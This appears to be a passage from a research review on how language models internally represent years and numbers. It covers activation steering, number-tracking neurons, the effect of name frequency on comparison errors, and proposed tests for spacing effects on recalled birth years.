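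How well the steering worked also depended on the target year. When Modell steered towards the 1950s, the model became less likely to complete the prompt with a year at all, which hardly happened for other decades. This could be because such works are rare in the training text, or because of the method itself. Each edit is 100 times the target's position on the curve, measured from the average position of all the works. If most of the works are recent, as seems likely, the 1950s lie farthest from the average and receive the largest edits. Edits that are too large can break the output. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a strong push towards "Paris" made Llama-3.1-8B repeat "Parisian" over and over. Making every edit the same length would show whether edit size explains the result.

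Modell's probe finds the function of the date that the hidden states predict best, whereas an ordinary linear probe predicts the date itself. At every layer, this function was very close to the date itself, so release years between 1950 and 2020 are, on average, nearly evenly spaced along the probe's direction. This is evidence against strong compression of recent years, at least for release dates and in this one direction.

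### Neurons that respond to numbers

Individual neurons could show more directly how a model represents magnitude. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* audited 17 models with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. In every model, the activation of the best neuron tracked the numbers 1 to 40, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.98 on numbers that the researchers had not used to select it.

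The response shapes the researchers found depended on how they chose the neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rose or fell. A neuron that responds most strongly to 20 and less to 1 and 40 has a low linear correlation, so this method misses it. When they ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted, they also found neurons that peak in this way. Peaked neurons made up 43% of the top 30 in Llama-3.1-70B and none in several Qwen models, although every model had some outside the top 30.

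The two kinds of neuron space numbers differently. If activation keeps rising as numbers increase, two numbers are farther apart where the rise is steeper. If neurons respond most to particular numbers, the distance depends on how narrow those peaks are and how many neurons respond to each part of the range. Researchers who select only neurons with a high linear correlation will always see what looks like a simple number line.

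Many of the peaked neurons responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between responses to digits and to words averaged 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. Digits and number words therefore seem to share part of their representation. Cacioli's comparison task relied on this overlap but did not test it.

The audit did not test whether changing these neurons changes the models' answers, but it did run this test on neurons for concepts such as Paris. Fixing the most selective neuron at a high value damaged the output without producing the concept, whereas shifting the whole hidden state produced it. A neuron that tracks numbers closely may likewise have little effect by itself. The range from 1 to 40 is also too short to show how models treat large numbers, and the audit did not include years.

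### Errors on rare years

If rare years lie closer together, as efficient coding predicts, a model might confuse them more often. But models could also make more mistakes with rare items for reasons unrelated to spacing.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) gives one such reason. Chan, Huang and colleagues trained small models on web text with added examples comparing, for instance, countries' areas or people's birth years. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever name had appeared more often so far. Later they favoured the name in a particular position, and then, with enough examples, learned to compare the values. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the correct answer was the more common name.

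When Chan and colleagues made the names about equally common in the training text, the models relied less on frequency and learned the comparison sooner. This is causal evidence that frequency affects answers, and the effect doesn't require any difference in spacing. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, although some tasks and model sizes lacked a phase.

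Asking a model both who was born earlier and who was born later would help to separate a tendency to pick famous names from the effects of spacing. Suppose a famous person and an obscure one were born a few years apart. If the model's hidden states for the two are too close together, it should make about as many mistakes on one question as on the other. If it tends to pick the famous name, it should make most of its mistakes when the obscure person is the right answer.

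When a model has to state a year, the wrong answers themselves could be informative. The table gives examples for someone born in 1732.

| Cause of the error | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring years lie too close together | 1730 or 1735 |
| The model gets one digit wrong | 1742 or 1832 |
| The model favours common numerals | A round or often-mentioned year, such as 1800 |
| The model has learned little about the person | Many different years within the person's era |

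Spacing is less likely to matter when the prompt already contains the years. A model can decide whether 1731 or 1738 is later by comparing the digits, and Llama and Qwen handled integers written as digits almost perfectly. Any effect of spacing on errors should be easier to find when the model has to recall the years.

Existing studies of recalled years can't provide this test because their samples leave out most of the relevant cases. Heinzerling and Inui chose well-known people, AlQuabeh and colleagues discarded wrong answers, and Modell used only works from 1950 onward. A test would need obscure people from many periods, including those whose birth years the model gets wrong.

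Heinzerling and Inui proposed a more direct test but left it to future work. A researcher would ask a model whether Albert Einstein or Karl Popper was born earlier, and check whether it answers correctly when the two are in the right order along the birth-year direction and incorrectly when they aren't. To test spacing as well, the researcher could group pairs of people by the number of years between their births and check whether, within each group, the model makes more mistakes on pairs that are closer together along that direction. The people in each group would need to be about equally well known, so that a preference for famous names could not produce the same result.
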